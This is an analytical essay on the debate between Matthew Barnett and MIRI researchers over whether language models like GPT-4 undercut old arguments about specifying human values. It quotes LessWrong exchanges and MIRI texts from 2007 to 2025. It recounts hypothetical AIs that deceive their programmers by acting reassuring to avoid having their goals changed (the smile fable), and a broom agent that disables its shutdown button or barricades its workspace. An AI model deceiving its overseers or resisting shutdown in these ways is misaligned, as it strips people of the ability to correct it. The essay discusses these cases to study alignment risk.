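John Wentworth, an alignment researcher outside MIRI, thought that Yudkowsky's reply hadn't explained the parts Barnett was missing. He tried to supply them with an imaginary machine, which works roughly like this:

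1. Take a hypercomputer, an imaginary computer with no practical limit on speed or memory.
2. Have it simulate the whole universe at the level of basic physics, from a vast number of different starting conditions.
3. Feed it real data, such as text. It favours the simulations that match the data and uses them to predict what comes next.
4. Give it the start of a conversation in which somebody asks a moral question. It will continue with an answer that a person might well give, because its simulations contain people.
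5. Now open up the machine and look for human values, so that you can make an AI pursue them.

The machine's simulations contain only particles, with no separate concept of human values that you could pick out. Wentworth says that finding values in these simulations would be no easier than finding them in the physics of our own world, even though you can inspect every part of the machine. Yet its answers would be at least as good as GPT-4's.

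He contrasts this with a mind that thinks in roughly the same concepts as people. A fairly small change might make such a mind pursue its own concept of human values, which would match ours. Engineers would need to ensure that the mind contains the right concept in a form the rest of the mind can refer to, and that the part that searches for plans aims at that concept. Wentworth regards specifying values and aiming an AI at them as two aspects of this one problem, so he didn't accept Barnett's neat division between them.

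The toy model shows that good answers don't prove a system contains a usable concept. It doesn't refute Barnett's claim, because his value function only has to return reliable answers, and Wentworth's machine would return them. The two disagree about whether reliable answers are enough. Wentworth thinks they aren't, because what people say about morality differs from what they value, and he expects a powerful AI that optimises hard for what people say to be fatal.

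GPT-4 is also unlikely to work like this machine. It has far too little computing power to simulate particles, so it must use shortcuts, some of which may resemble human concepts. In another LessWrong exchange, one participant argued that you could find the matching parts of an AI's world model by expressing a concept in English sentences. The other replied that even if matching parts exist, you still have to know which ones they are or have some other way to point the AI at them. Language models make it look more likely that such parts exist than Wentworth's machine suggests, but they leave open how to identify those parts or otherwise point the AI at them.

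Wentworth said the same problem arises for more modest targets, such as corrigibility or just not killing everyone. These may be easier to aim at if an AI is more likely to form the concepts on its own. A commenter on MIRI's side was less hopeful, writing that corrigibility isn't in the training data because humans don't have it as a value. Someone else objected that people write about it, so a model can learn what it means. Both can be right, because people can write about the concept of corrigibility without having it as a value.

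### Which claim the replies answered

Barnett complained that Yudkowsky was answering "a stock character", someone who believes MIRI expected AIs not to understand people. He had a point, because Yudkowsky spent much of his first reply arguing against that belief. Bensinger also didn't address Barnett's position when he remarked that people often wrongly think MIRI's case depended on AIs being bad at language.

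Other parts of the replies do address Barnett's argument. One commenter, trying to reconcile the two sides, pointed out that even if people can query a value function, the step that makes the AI care still has to go exactly right. This bears on Barnett's conclusion that alignment is easier than MIRI thought, but it doesn't contradict his claim that specifying values has become easier.

Bensinger changed his answer after Barnett explained the difference between a model that understands values and a function that people can use. He called the clarification helpful and said that MIRI had never considered such a function an important part of the alignment problem or expected it to solve much of the problem. This answers Barnett directly, though whether Bensinger is right about MIRI's past views depends on what the old texts say. He sees the main problem as aiming a superintelligence at any specific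 goal safely and reliably, and choosing the right goal as a smaller but not trivial additional step.

Soares also started from the claim Barnett had disowned. When Barnett corrected him, Soares apologised for making him repeat himself, but said he could still "only barely maybe half-see" the argument. He then discussed whether GPT-4 can pick out concepts that are safe to optimise for.

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* records Barnett's position that arguments missing from MIRI's material before 2018 fell outside his thesis. In his exchange with Barnett, Wentworth said the old texts had caused so much confusion because the view behind them was extremely difficult to explain. He thought this view had hardly changed since 2016, and that most of the historical arguments were attempts to express it through "leaky analogies". This may be true, but it makes Barnett's charge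 very hard to test, because anything in the texts that counts against MIRI could be a flaw in the analogy rather than part of the view.

The replies are weakest on behaviour. In the later exchange under the parable, the commenter cubefox wrote that instruction-trained models not only understand what people want but largely do it, at least when the task is to produce text. Cubefox admitted exceptions, such as models that write a rhyming poem when asked for one that doesn't rhyme. Barnett agreed and asked how capable an AI would have to be before MIRI expected it to start misreading its instructions. Yudkowsky had already acknowledged that developers can "cajole" current systems into using what they know. He thought it was a mistake to conclude that alignment is easy, but said that explaining why would take a separate post. Kovařík comes closer to an answer by demanding robustness, which current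 good behaviour doesn't establish.

### How MIRI puts it since 2025

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AIs through training rather than designing them part by part, and that an AI trained to behave in a certain way will end up with drives that only partly match what its developers wanted. They compare this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. The AI in this argument knows what its developers intended, just as people know that sugar provides energy.

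The book also stresses that people get only one try at aligning an AI powerful enough to kill them. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, recalled the book's answer to those who hope to arrange several tries, which is that you still get only one try at making that arrangement work. He was responding, in *Max Harms's Shortform*, to a critic who objected to arguments about what "most" possible goals are like. The critic pointed out that most of the directions in which you could fire a gun miss the target, but this tells you little about your chances if you are aiming.

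Harms agreed that the size of the space of possible values is not a good argument by itself. He called it one half of a pincer, the other half being that "our optimization pressure towards aligned goals is weak". This states the case more clearly than the 13,333 bits alone, because it separates how rare aligned goals are from how well developers can steer an AI towards them.

It also makes GPT-4 more relevant than the ball-bearing analogy suggests. A model that judges outcomes well can supply more and better feedback, which strengthens the pressure wherever its judgements are sound. Better feedback can't do much about Bensinger's AI that makes diamonds for the sake of pi, because that AI would get the same feedback as one that wanted diamonds.

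## The view that the surprise was understanding arriving before superintelligence

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people like. Several commenters accepted this but thought it missed the point, because GPT-4 is nowhere near a superintelligence. One of them, gallabytes, wrote that everyone agreed a superintelligence would understand whatever humans understand, so the dispute was "entirely about the things that you encounter before superintelligence". According to gallabytes, Yudkowsky had expected AIs to grasp human concepts and preferences only after becoming superintelligent, or very slightly before, and had treated this as a major part of the problem. gallabytes thought progress had been much more gradual than that, and that people should learn something from which abilities came first.

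Martin Randall held a similar view, and Barnett suggested something close to it in a footnote. Barnett guessed that MIRI's writers had thought objectives were hard to specify partly because they expected machines to understand language only just before reaching general intelligence, which would be too late to use that understanding for alignment.

### Why the order matters

Suppose the first AI that understands what people want is also powerful enough to overrule them. Its developers have to choose its goal before they switch it on, when no machine can yet help them describe what they want. They can't safely ask it for help afterwards, because if they chose badly, the AI has a reason to mislead them and may be able to stop them from changing its goal.

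If that understanding comes years earlier, in a system too weak to do much damage, developers can question the system, compare its answers with people's, and look for cases it gets wrong. They can also train the next system to match its answers, and start again if the result is bad.

If AI becomes useful for judging outcomes before it becomes dangerous, developers have the time in between to use its judgement. On the view that gallabytes attributed to Yudkowsky, that gap would be close to zero, or AI might even become dangerous first. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and nobody had built a superintelligence by the end of 2026, so the gap is already several years long. But the extra time only helps if developers can find a way to get what a model understands into another AI's goals before AI becomes dangerous.

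Gradual progress also makes it easier to test methods. gallabytes pointed out that researchers can usually try a deep learning method on small models that will never be very capable, then on steadily larger ones. If the method keeps working, alignment remains an engineering problem. But gallabytes accepted that there might be a problem if the largest systems need techniques that don't work on smaller ones, because nobody could practise them in advance. MIRI's writers expect something like this, since they think methods that rely on human supervision will fail once an AI makes plans that people can't assess.

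### Two pictures of how people would build an AI

Another commenter thought the disagreement came from two different pictures of what an advanced AI would consist of. In the older picture, which the commenter attributed to MIRI, developers build the AI out of parts that are good at abstract reasoning and contain nothing about human values. The AI works out what people value once it is running, but its developers have to specify what it should preserve before then, when it contains no representation of those values for them to refer to.

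In the newer picture, the parts already contain human concepts when developers put them together. The commenter thought being able to point directly at those concepts would be real progress, but admitted this was still hard because researchers were not good at interpreting or steering language models.

Suppose the designers of the office block AI start with a planner that knows nothing about people. They can refer to its sensors, so they tell it to reduce the number of moving objects to zero. After a month of watching the building, the planner has learned what a person is, what an injury is, and what the designers meant. But its goal still refers to moving objects, and nothing it has learned gives it a reason to change the goal. If the designers had started with a language model, they could have used its concept of an injured person from the beginning, at least by asking it to score each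 plan.

Soares accepted part of this contrast. He agreed that language models aren't subject to one possible argument for pessimism, which is that an AI grown from a mathematically simple "seed" with little exposure to people might find humanity completely foreign. But he didn't particularly remember anyone making that argument. He remembered people saying that the AI could of course learn what it needed to know about human values by reading Wikipedia and observing some humans, and that the hard part was making it care about them.

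His recollection is compatible with gallabytes's argument. An AI that learns about values by reading Wikipedia may already have a goal that its developers chose earlier. Soares was describing what the AI would eventually know, whereas gallabytes was interested in whether developers could use that knowledge while still building the AI.

### The evidence about what people expected

When someone asked gallabytes for a source, Barnett offered a 2010 comment on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a LessWrong post by multifoliaterose about the public image of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. The commenter, a sceptic, objected that nobody could reliably predict new technologies. The sceptic could imagine a machine someday understanding an English sentence, or telling the foreground of a picture from the background, but thought that a superintelligence in control of the Earth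 "strains credibility".

Another commenter replied that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", just as Einstein was only a little cleverer than George W. Bush. The commenter said the sceptic sounded like someone sixty years earlier who could imagine a computer playing legal chess, but not one beating several grandmasters at once. Computers had made that leap in only a few decades, and the commenter doubted that going from understanding English to controlling the Earth would take as long. Yudkowsky replied "Well said" and added that he would try to remember the line.

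One reader objected at the time that people a few decades earlier might just as eagerly have said that controlling the Earth was only modestly harder than playing good chess, which had almost certainly proved false. Others answered that understanding requires a much deeper model of the world than playing chess does. One of them thought a fairer comparison would be a program that could learn any board game to expert level without anyone coding in the rules. DeepMind's MuZero came close to this in 2019, and it was nowhere near able to control the Earth. Abilities that seem to require general intelligence can therefore arrive well before it.

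Barnett thought the 2010 exchange provided "some support" for what gallabytes had said about Yudkowsky. This baffled Bensinger, who asked how expecting slow progress in language could show that Yudkowsky considered language a major part of the alignment problem. He thought that if Yudkowsky and Soares had believed this for years, they would have said so outright. He also vouched for them, having worked with them for ten years.

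Barnett replied that Bensinger had changed the claim. In his view, MIRI could have seen it as a serious obstacle that machines would understand language too late to help, without thinking that language was a difficult part of alignment. Barnett added that expecting machines to understand language very late might explain why Yudkowsky illustrated alignment with a device that throws your mother out of a building.

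Two other commenters thought the remark was only about timing. One read it as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive soon after machines understood language. Chris van Merwijk argued that this prediction hadn't failed, because it allowed up to a few decades between the two.

The context favours the timing interpretation. The people in the 2010 exchange were arguing about whether superintelligence was a credible prospect, not about how to give one a goal. Yudkowsky praised the line but didn't write it, and praising a quip is weak evidence that he accepted everything it implies. The exchange is some evidence that he thought the two abilities were close together, but we can learn very little from it about whether he thought this made alignment harder.

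Bensinger himself gave better evidence about the forecast. He wrote that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, for example before it could match humans at science in general, and that this had changed some of their models of AI. But he thought it could make alignment look easy only to someone who had believed that poor language ability was a big part of why alignment looked hard. He argued that if anyone at MIRI had believed that, it should be easy to find Yudkowsky or Soares saying so in the previous 20 years.

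Bensinger's concession largely settles the question of timing in gallabytes's favour, but not whether MIRI's writers also thought that late understanding was a major part of the problem. Bensinger's challenge is a little too narrow, because people often leave shared assumptions unstated. If nobody in 2010 expected a weak machine to understand people, MIRI's writers had little reason to explain how their plans would change if one did.

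### Randall's account of a general change of mind

Randall didn't treat this as a mistake that only MIRI had made. He wrote that "we" had changed beliefs between about 2007 and 2023. He chose "we" partly because he thought this was true of people in general and partly to make his readers less defensive.

According to Randall, people in 2007 thought that human values were too complex to write into a utility function by hand and that nobody could safely extract even an approximation of them, so they looked for alternatives such as corrigibility. By 2023, in his account, they had learned that a properly trained language model could extract approximate values without causing human extinction "(yet)".

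He considered GPT-4 conclusive evidence of this, but thought GPT-3 had already changed many people's minds, and he imagined that experts, including MIRI's, had worked it out even earlier. This might explain why some participants found GPT-4 unremarkable, since someone who had already changed their mind by 2021 or 2022 would have had little left to learn from it.

Randall thought the change was important because it affects which plans are available. If developers can't extract human values safely, they may have to build an AI around a more accessible target, such as corrigibility, and preserve that property as the AI becomes more intelligent. Yudkowsky thinks this is very hard because corrigibility conflicts with how capable systems pursue goals. If developers can extract and use human values early, Randall suggested, they might find a "basin of attraction" around those values, meaning that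 an AI that started close enough would tend to move closer.

Randall nevertheless credited Barnett with answering only half of one item, number 24, in Yudkowsky's 2022 "List of Lethalities", and he thought the rest of the list was enough to kill humanity about 42.5 times. In that item, Yudkowsky distinguishes between two approaches to alignment. Developers could try to build an AI that pursues humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer, or a corrigible AI that doesn't fully share human values. Extracting human values is mainly relevant to the CEV approach, which is probably why Randall counted it as half an item. Even half may be too much credit, since CEV is a far more demanding target than an average person's judgement.

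Solving one item on the list might make little difference by itself. If the list contains 43 independent obstacles and people have a 90% chance of overcoming each, their chance of overcoming all of them is 0.9^43, or about 1.1%. Removing one obstacle completely raises this to only about 1.2%. But the obstacles are probably not independent, since a model that can judge outcomes might also help developers train other systems, supervise them, or notice when something has gone wrong. The value of early understanding therefore depends mostly on how much it helps with the other items.

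### Whether early understanding helps

One reply to gallabytes is that the surprise was about forecasting rather than alignment. Yudkowsky wrote that "intermediate trajectories are harder to predict than endpoints", so failing to foresee GPT-4 didn't undermine his view of where AI would end up. A MIRI supporter had made a similar defence in 2010, in the comments under *Existential Risk and Public Relations*. He or she told the sceptic that the organisation's main arguments didn't rely on a single detailed forecast, because several technologies could lead to the same broad outcome.

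Another commenter in 2023 argued that the only real surprise was that a system clearly below human level could be so fluent. Once you accept that, GPT-4's moral judgement is easy to explain as the result of excellent language skills, a huge store of knowledge, and a modest ability to reason. MIRI had always said that the hard problems begin at about human level, so a weaker system provides little evidence about them.

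This is a good defence of MIRI's claims about superintelligence itself, but a less convincing one of its overall pessimism, because people's chances also depend on the tools they have before superintelligence arrives. If those tools are useful, an error in forecasting them is also an error about alignment.

Bensinger doubted that they were useful enough. He was fairly sure that if you had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that researchers would solve much of language processing years before superintelligence, he wouldn't have said that this solved a major part of the problem. Bensinger asked for concrete ways good language ability would help people if superintelligence were, say, eight years away.

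In response, gallabytes suggested forcing AI systems to "think out loud" by making their reasoning pass through text that people can read. gallabytes argued that language is rich enough for such systems to be competitive with other designs and often better, and added that Bensinger should be able to come up with more ideas if he thought about it for five minutes, timed by a clock.

Bensinger pointed out that MIRI had already taken an interest in this idea through its Visible Thoughts Project, which aimed to collect stories annotated with the thoughts behind them so that researchers could train models to show their reasoning. He readily agreed that language models opened up research directions with some chance of being "at least a tiny bit useful". But he didn't think they were a breakthrough on the problem, and he asked whether gallabytes really believed that this idea and four others like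 it would solve a major part of it.

The suggestion looks better now than it did in 2023, because newer models write out reasoning that people can monitor, while the older picture was of a planner that reasoned silently. However, the written reasoning may leave out some of what determines the model's answer, so it may not fully reveal the model's goals.

Yudkowsky replied differently, saying that gallabytes had overlooked a much larger piece of bad news. He called it "a huge update against alignment success" that AI was being built through deep learning at all, because deep learning is so opaque. He allowed that language models were a small update in the other direction, since with some cleverness people might make sentences in human language essential to an AI's thinking. But he saw little hope in a model that answers questions about values, because he wouldn't want to put its predictions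 of what people say about morality in charge of a superintelligence.

Noosphere89, another commenter, objected that neural networks are "white boxes", because developers can read and change every number inside them. Someone replied that seeing the numbers doesn't mean understanding how they produce an answer. Both points are correct. Access to the numbers allows training to adjust a model's behaviour precisely, but it doesn't show developers which goal they have given the model.

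Opacity weakens the argument from order because deep learning, which produced the early understanding, also made AI systems opaque. In the older picture, developers would have known which part of the AI contained its goal but would have had no human concepts to put there. Language models provide the concepts, but developers don't know how to find a model's goal or whether it is stored in one place. They can still use the model's answers to train another system, but must then judge that system mostly by its behavior.

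The commenter hairyfigment called the recent results some evidence that alignment would be easier to solve for something like a Manhattan Project, but added that this didn't mean anyone was on track to solve it.

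## What the writings of 2007 to 2018 said about specifying values

The disputed texts are public but hard to interpret, because their writers usually had in mind an AI that picks whatever actions score best on a utility function supplied by its programmers. For such an AI, writing the function down and giving the AI its goal are almost the same step. If a MIRI writer said it was hard to get the utility function right, this could mean that it is hard to find a function that judges outcomes well, which is how Barnett reads it, or that it is hard to get an AI to pursue good outcomes, which is what MIRI's side says it meant all along.

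Barnett thought the historical argument depended mostly on whether "value specification" had included inner alignment. He found it implausible that it had, and thought the texts were ambiguous even on a charitable reading. Bensinger disagreed and went through Barnett's quotations one at a time, because he thought MIRI's writers wouldn't convince anyone who suspected them of revising history if they just kept insisting on what they used to believe.

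### Wishes and smiles, 2007 to 2009

Yudkowsky opens his 2007 parable of the burning building by sorting genies into three kinds: those you can safely ask to do what you should wish for, those with which no wish is safe, and those that aren't very powerful or intelligent. The Outcome Pump is of the second kind. Near the end he states his main claim, that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He argues that you can't know in advance which of your values you will need in order to judge how a genie carries out a wish.

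Barnett took this to mean that the problem is to extract all the judgements you would make and put them into the wish. He noted that Yudkowsky locates these judgements in your own brain, which suggests the standard is an ordinary person's judgement and not an ideal morality. Lauro Langosco thought the central problem had always been getting an AI to care. He pointed to Yudkowsky's remark that a safe genie must share the values that led you to make the wish. Barnett replied that sharing values probably requires solving both problems.

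Bensinger also answered a critic who thought the parable relied on AI being bad at language. He wrote that even if the Pump were a good conversationalist, you would still have to get the right content into its goals. He pointed out that Yudkowsky reused the example in a 2011 paper while explicitly discussing what goes into an agent's utility function. This answers the point about language well, but it doesn't count against Barnett, because a better specification of what you want is also content for a utility function.

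Yudkowsky cited the parable himself nine months later, which is better evidence of what he thought it showed. In *Magical Categories*, published in August 2008, he wrote that people underestimate how complex their own concepts are, and so underestimate how hard it is to teach a concept through examples. He added in brackets that they also underestimate "the difficulty of describing the concept directly", and referred readers to the parable. Describing a concept directly is very close to what Barnett meant by specification.

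The 2008 essay is a reply to Bill Hibbard. In 2001 he had proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring what they learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky had objected that such an AI would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, and wouldn't be fooled by a molecular picture.

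Yudkowsky's answer is partly mathematical. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept such as "smile" puts each image either in or out, so the number of possible concepts is

2^(2^65,536).

Each labelled image rules out half of the remaining concepts. After a million labels, 2^(2^65,536 − 1,000,000) concepts still fit every label. Which of them the learner picks depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some generalisations over others. He illustrates this with a story, which he says may not be true, about a network that the US Army wanted to use to find camouflaged tanks. The network passed its tests, but it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because all the researchers' photographs of tanks came from cloudy days.

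He thought values were especially hard to teach this way because new technology creates cases that no earlier example covers. An AI can't learn from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether switching off a patient's life support is murder, since nobody then was on life support. He concluded that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", and contrasted this with the novice's belief that the problem is to coerce an AI that has desires of its own.

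Barnett didn't discuss this essay in his post, although it supports him better than most of what he quoted. In it, Yudkowsky mocks a plan to train a network on good and bad examples and connect it to a machine that maximises expected utility, which is very similar to the plan Barnett and Kokotajlo later discussed. He objects mostly to the network's idea of "good" and says little about how to connect the network to the machine.

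The reading on MIRI's side is also reasonable. Hibbard wanted the learned concept to become the AI's values, so communicating the concept would mean getting it into the AI's preferences. Nothing in the essay suggests that a superintelligence couldn't work out what Hibbard meant. In another LessWrong thread, a commenter took old passages about learning from examples to mean that even after giving the AI a million examples, you don't know what it will care about, and not because it is too stupid to learn what you wanted.

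Near the end, Yudkowsky supposes that Hibbard manages to teach an AI exactly which facial expressions people would call smiles. The result is still a disaster, because once the AI is powerful enough it wires your face into a permanent smile and starts making copies. Smiles are the wrong thing to maximise, so this is still a failure of specification. Yudkowsky doesn't argue that a perfect concept of "good" would fail in the same way.

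Hibbard later amended his plan so that human agreement would refine the AI's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would then mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms. This objection applies more closely to modern practice, because developers use human approval to train language models.

In *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain almost nothing worthwhile unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human values reliably and in detail. For example, an AI that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated forever. He is describing how accurate the goals must be, which does little to settle whether the hard step is writing accurate goals or instilling them.

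### Two texts of 2013

In 2013 Yudkowsky condensed his case into five theses, including the complexity of value. He thought one implication was a "Large bounded extra difficulty of Friendliness". The difficulty is large because there is a lot to get right, and bounded because human values are finite. Barnett cited this to show that MIRI used complexity as a premise for the claim that alignment is hard.

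The quotation does show that, but "Friendliness" covers the whole job of making an AI safe, so we can't tell from the quotation which step complexity makes harder. Bensinger agreed that complexity is part of the difficulty, but said it matters only because the right goal has to get into the AI.

Barnett had a better quotation for this purpose from Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky explained alignment in the mid-2010s. Its page on complexity of value describes complexity as "a further idea above and beyond the orthogonality thesis", which holds that an AI can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so becoming cleverer won't make it good. On this account, there are two reasons for concern, that an AI won't pursue human values automatically and that those values are complicated. This agrees with Barnett's claim that MIRI had more than one difficulty in mind.

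The other text is Bensinger's essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Bensinger imagines programmers who write a utility function for a "seed" AI, which then improves itself until it is superintelligent. The programmers don't fully understand human values, so they write a flawed function, and the AI pursues it exactly. By the time the AI knows what they meant, it has no reason to change. The essay's title has become a slogan for MIRI's side and seems to describe an AI that understands its instructions and ignores them, but Barnett pointed out that the essay makes a different argument.

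Bensinger considers the obvious fix of telling the seed AI to adopt better values once it is clever enough to understand them. He rejects it because "that sentence has to actually be coded in to the AI", and the seed can't yet understand the words. This specification problem arises because the AI can't help with its own instructions.

*The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* (2023), a LessWrong post published two weeks after Barnett's, explains why this assumption once seemed sensible. If an AI might improve very rapidly and unpredictably, it would be madness to let it learn before you had aligned it, because it might escape before you could stop it. The post argues that deep networks don't improve that unpredictably, at least below human level, and that people should change their thinking to reflect this.

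In 2023 Bensinger accepted Barnett's reading of the essay. He thought he would have agreed at the time that a young AI won't share your values just because it understands them, but he didn't recall saying so explicitly. By then he found some of the essay false or confusing, particularly the idea that anyone could give an AI a hand-written utility function. He also warned against treating the essay as MIRI's view. Some MIRI staff liked it, but he wrote it soon after first learning about the subject and before he had worked there. These caveats make the essay's slogan weak evidence for either side.

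### The Arbital pages

Barnett took his definition of value identification from Arbital, which describes it as "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent" and distinguishing them from worthless ones. The page's writer expected complexity of value to be a central difficulty. Bensinger answered that the page is a three-sentence stub and that MIRI's website doesn't use the term. He also wasn't sure whether "pinpointing" meant pinpointing outcomes in the agent's beliefs or in its goals. The phrase "to an advanced agent" leaves this open, because you could point something out to an agent either to inform it or to direct it.

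Barnett's most impressive quotation comes from another Arbital page, on the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that defers to people because it is uncertain about what they value may stop deferring once it has learned all it can from them. The page's writer, who Barnett assumed was Yudkowsky, discusses the "central problem of value identification in superintelligence" and says that, ideally, people would have a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value. A superintelligence would be very good at working out the physical facts, so having the function "probably solves the whole problem".

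The page also suggests writing a simpler rule for working out human values from all the evidence, instead of writing down the values directly. But the writer thought that, as of 2017, critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal for such a rule.

Barnett saw two ways to interpret this. Yudkowsky might have wanted a function far better than human judgement, which Barnett thought was more than survival requires. Or Yudkowsky might have considered the problem unsolved in roughly Barnett's sense, in which case Barnett thought language models had since come close to solving it.

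The Arbital page is hard to reconcile with Bensinger's later statement that MIRI never considered a queryable value function an important part of alignment. However, the function it describes would have to do much more than GPT-4 does. A user who describes a burning building to GPT-4 in English has already identified the mother, the fire and the stairs. The Arbital function would receive only the positions and states of particles, and would have to find the people among them before evaluating how they were doing. It would also have to return people's true values rather than an average person's verdict. The phrase "the whole problem" could mean all of value identification rather than all of alignment, although Barnett's reading is natural too.

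Arbital's pages on task-directed AGI set a standard closer to Barnett's. A task-directed AGI is a general AI that carries out limited jobs for its operators instead of running the world according to its own idea of the good. Barnett understood Yudkowsky to recommend building this kind first. On his reading, Yudkowsky thought in 2015 that teaching even such an AI which outcomes its operators wanted was hard, though perhaps easier than describing everything people value. Barnett considered GPT-4 substantial progress on this problem, because it does what users mean, points out ambiguities and completes limited tasks safely. This is one of his better arguments, because it doesn't depend on GPT-4 having captured all of human morality.

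### The technical agenda and *The Value Learning Problem*

MIRI's 2014 technical agenda, which Barnett quoted in its 2017 version, says in its section on value specification that a reliable and error-tolerant AI could still do harm if it had the wrong goals. Its example is a system built to cure cancer that steals resources, destroys the biosphere to make room for robotic laboratories, and kidnaps test subjects. The designers meant "cure cancer without doing anything bad", but the last part depends on a lot of shared human knowledge.

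Both sides found support in the next few sentences. The paper says that a system "smart enough to figure out the intended goals" is not sufficient, because someone must also deliberately build it to pursue them. Similarly, people know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction, but this doesn't make them want to give up birth control. Bensinger quoted the passage to show that MIRI never thought the problem was getting an AI to work out what people want.

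In a passage Barnett also quoted, the authors call it "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks" to write out everything the operators intend in a form a machine can read. In the same passage, they suggest that an AI could learn values from training data, much as programs can learn to recognise cats from examples even though nobody can write a rule for recognising them.

The agenda therefore contains both of Barnett's tasks, and it shows that MIRI had already proposed learning values from data. Barnett was right that MIRI thought values were very hard to write down. But GPT-4 didn't refute that claim, since nobody wrote down its values by hand. GPT-4 is better evidence against pessimism about how well an AI could learn values.

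Barnett's most direct quotation comes from Soares's paper *The Value Learning Problem* (2016): "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." Barnett answered that GPT-4 was already pretty good at extracting preferences from human data. Bensinger replied by quoting the rest of the paragraph, which describes a different task. The programmers want to find the part of the AI's existing model of its operator that represents the operator's preferences, and connect it to the AI's own goals.

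This is hard because the AI's picture of the world may change. Soares gives the example of an AI whose goal is to produce diamonds. Its programmers define that goal in terms of the carbon atoms in its original model of physics. Later the AI adopts a theory that predicts everything better, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. It may find no carbon atoms there, so nearly all outcomes look equally good to it. Its actions then depend on the tiny chance that it lives in a universe where carbon atoms really are basic. Soares calls this kind of problem ontology identification, and expects it to arise with the AI's model of a person too, which might start as a simple set of preferences and end up as cells, atoms and quantum fields.

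Bensinger is right about this quotation, because answering moral questions well isn't the kind of extraction Soares meant. He is also right that Soares repeatedly distinguished understanding from acting. Soares pointed to the abstract, which warns that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". The paper also states that choosing correctly can't be reduced to predicting accurately.

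But elsewhere Soares writes that learning values from examples requires both building something that classifies outcomes from labelled data and finding what the labels refer to in the AI's world model. The classifier is close to Barnett's value function, and language models are a large step towards building one. They help much less with finding what the labels refer to in another AI's world model.

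### The AI that wanted smiles

Yudkowsky returned to smiles in a 2016 talk, *AI Alignment: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start*. Programmers build an AI to produce smiles, and while it is weak it can only do this by making the people around it happy. As it becomes more capable, it asks, "Can I inject heroin into people?" The programmers refuse and add a penalty for giving people drugs. The AI then considers altering brains so that they make their own opiates, which the penalty doesn't cover. By now it understands the programmers well enough to realise that they wouldn't want this and would change its utility function if they found out, so it behaves reassuringly. They conclude that it is getting better at moral questions.

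Barnett took the fable to mean that misspecified goals were one of the main reasons Yudkowsky thought alignment was hard, because it comes just after Yudkowsky asks why anyone should expect difficulty. Bensinger answered that the AI in the fable speaks good English and understands the programmers perfectly well. He thought the lesson was that a goal which works under weak optimisation can fail when a more capable AI pursues it. In his view, Yudkowsky chose smiles only because everyone can see how they would go wrong, and far more complicated goals tend to fail too, in ways that are harder to see.

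These readings are mostly compatible. The programmers chose a bad goal and their patch didn't fix it, so the fable is about misspecification. It isn't about an AI that fails to understand people, but Barnett never suggested that it was. Bensinger's lesson adds that any replacement for smiles would have to remain a good specification even when an AI searches very hard for ways to score well.

Yudkowsky was already describing an AI that behaves reassuringly, but whose programmers can learn little about its goals from its good answers. People who remember the old worry as only about literal-minded genies have forgotten this.

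### The broom and the cauldron

Soares used a gentler example in a 2017 talk at Google, which he posted as *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and the broom keeps going until it floods the workshop. Soares called this a "pretty realistic" picture of AI.

Suppose the broom assigns a utility of 1 to a full cauldron and 0 to anything else. Its expected utility is then

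1 × P(full) + 0 × P(not full) = P(full).

After a few trips, the cauldron looks full, and the broom is 99.9% sure that it is. There might be a slow leak, or its sensors might be faulty. If it stops now, its expected utility is 0.999. If it keeps pouring, water runs over the floor, but the broom becomes 99.99% sure and its expected utility rises to 0.9999. The wet floor doesn't reduce this gain of 0.0009, because it doesn't appear in the utility function. Another hour of pouring might raise the probability to 99.999%, for a further gain of 0.00009. The gains keep shrinking but never reach zero, so the broom never has a reason to stop.

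Mickey could subtract 0.01 for a flooded floor. Continuing to pour would then be worth 0.9999 − 0.01 = 0.9899, so the broom would stop at 0.999. But if it could reach 99.99% by barricading the workshop so nobody could knock over the cauldron, it would still gain 0.0009, because Mickey set no penalty for barricades. He could also subtract 0.0001 for each extra action. The broom would then stop eventually, but this would rule out harmful plans only if they all took enough actions to use up the gain.

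A shutdown button doesn't solve this. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Mickey presses it before the cauldron is full, which leaves the broom with a utility of 0. With the button working, the broom's expected utility is 0.9 × 0.9999, or about 0.9. Disabling the button first raises this to 0.9999, a gain of about 0.1, which is more than a hundred times what the broom gained by flooding the floor.

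Mickey might instead give the broom a utility of 1 for being shut down. The broom would then press the button itself and leave the cauldron empty, because a certain 1 is better than 0.9999. If he sets the utility of shutdown to exactly what the broom expects from carrying on, it has no reason to interfere with him, but it also has no reason to keep the button working or to tell him that the wire has come loose.

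Barnett read the example as one of bad specification. The broom follows the instruction literally, and Soares says the objective "left out a bunch of other terms Mickey cares about". Barnett didn't expect AI systems of the near future to fail dramatically at anything like it. He also noted that Soares drew separate arrows for the objective and for the process that maximises it, and placed the critical work "mostly in designing an effective value learning process" and in connecting the maximiser to the result correctly. Barnett took this to mean that MIRI was worried about both the objective and the process that maximises it.

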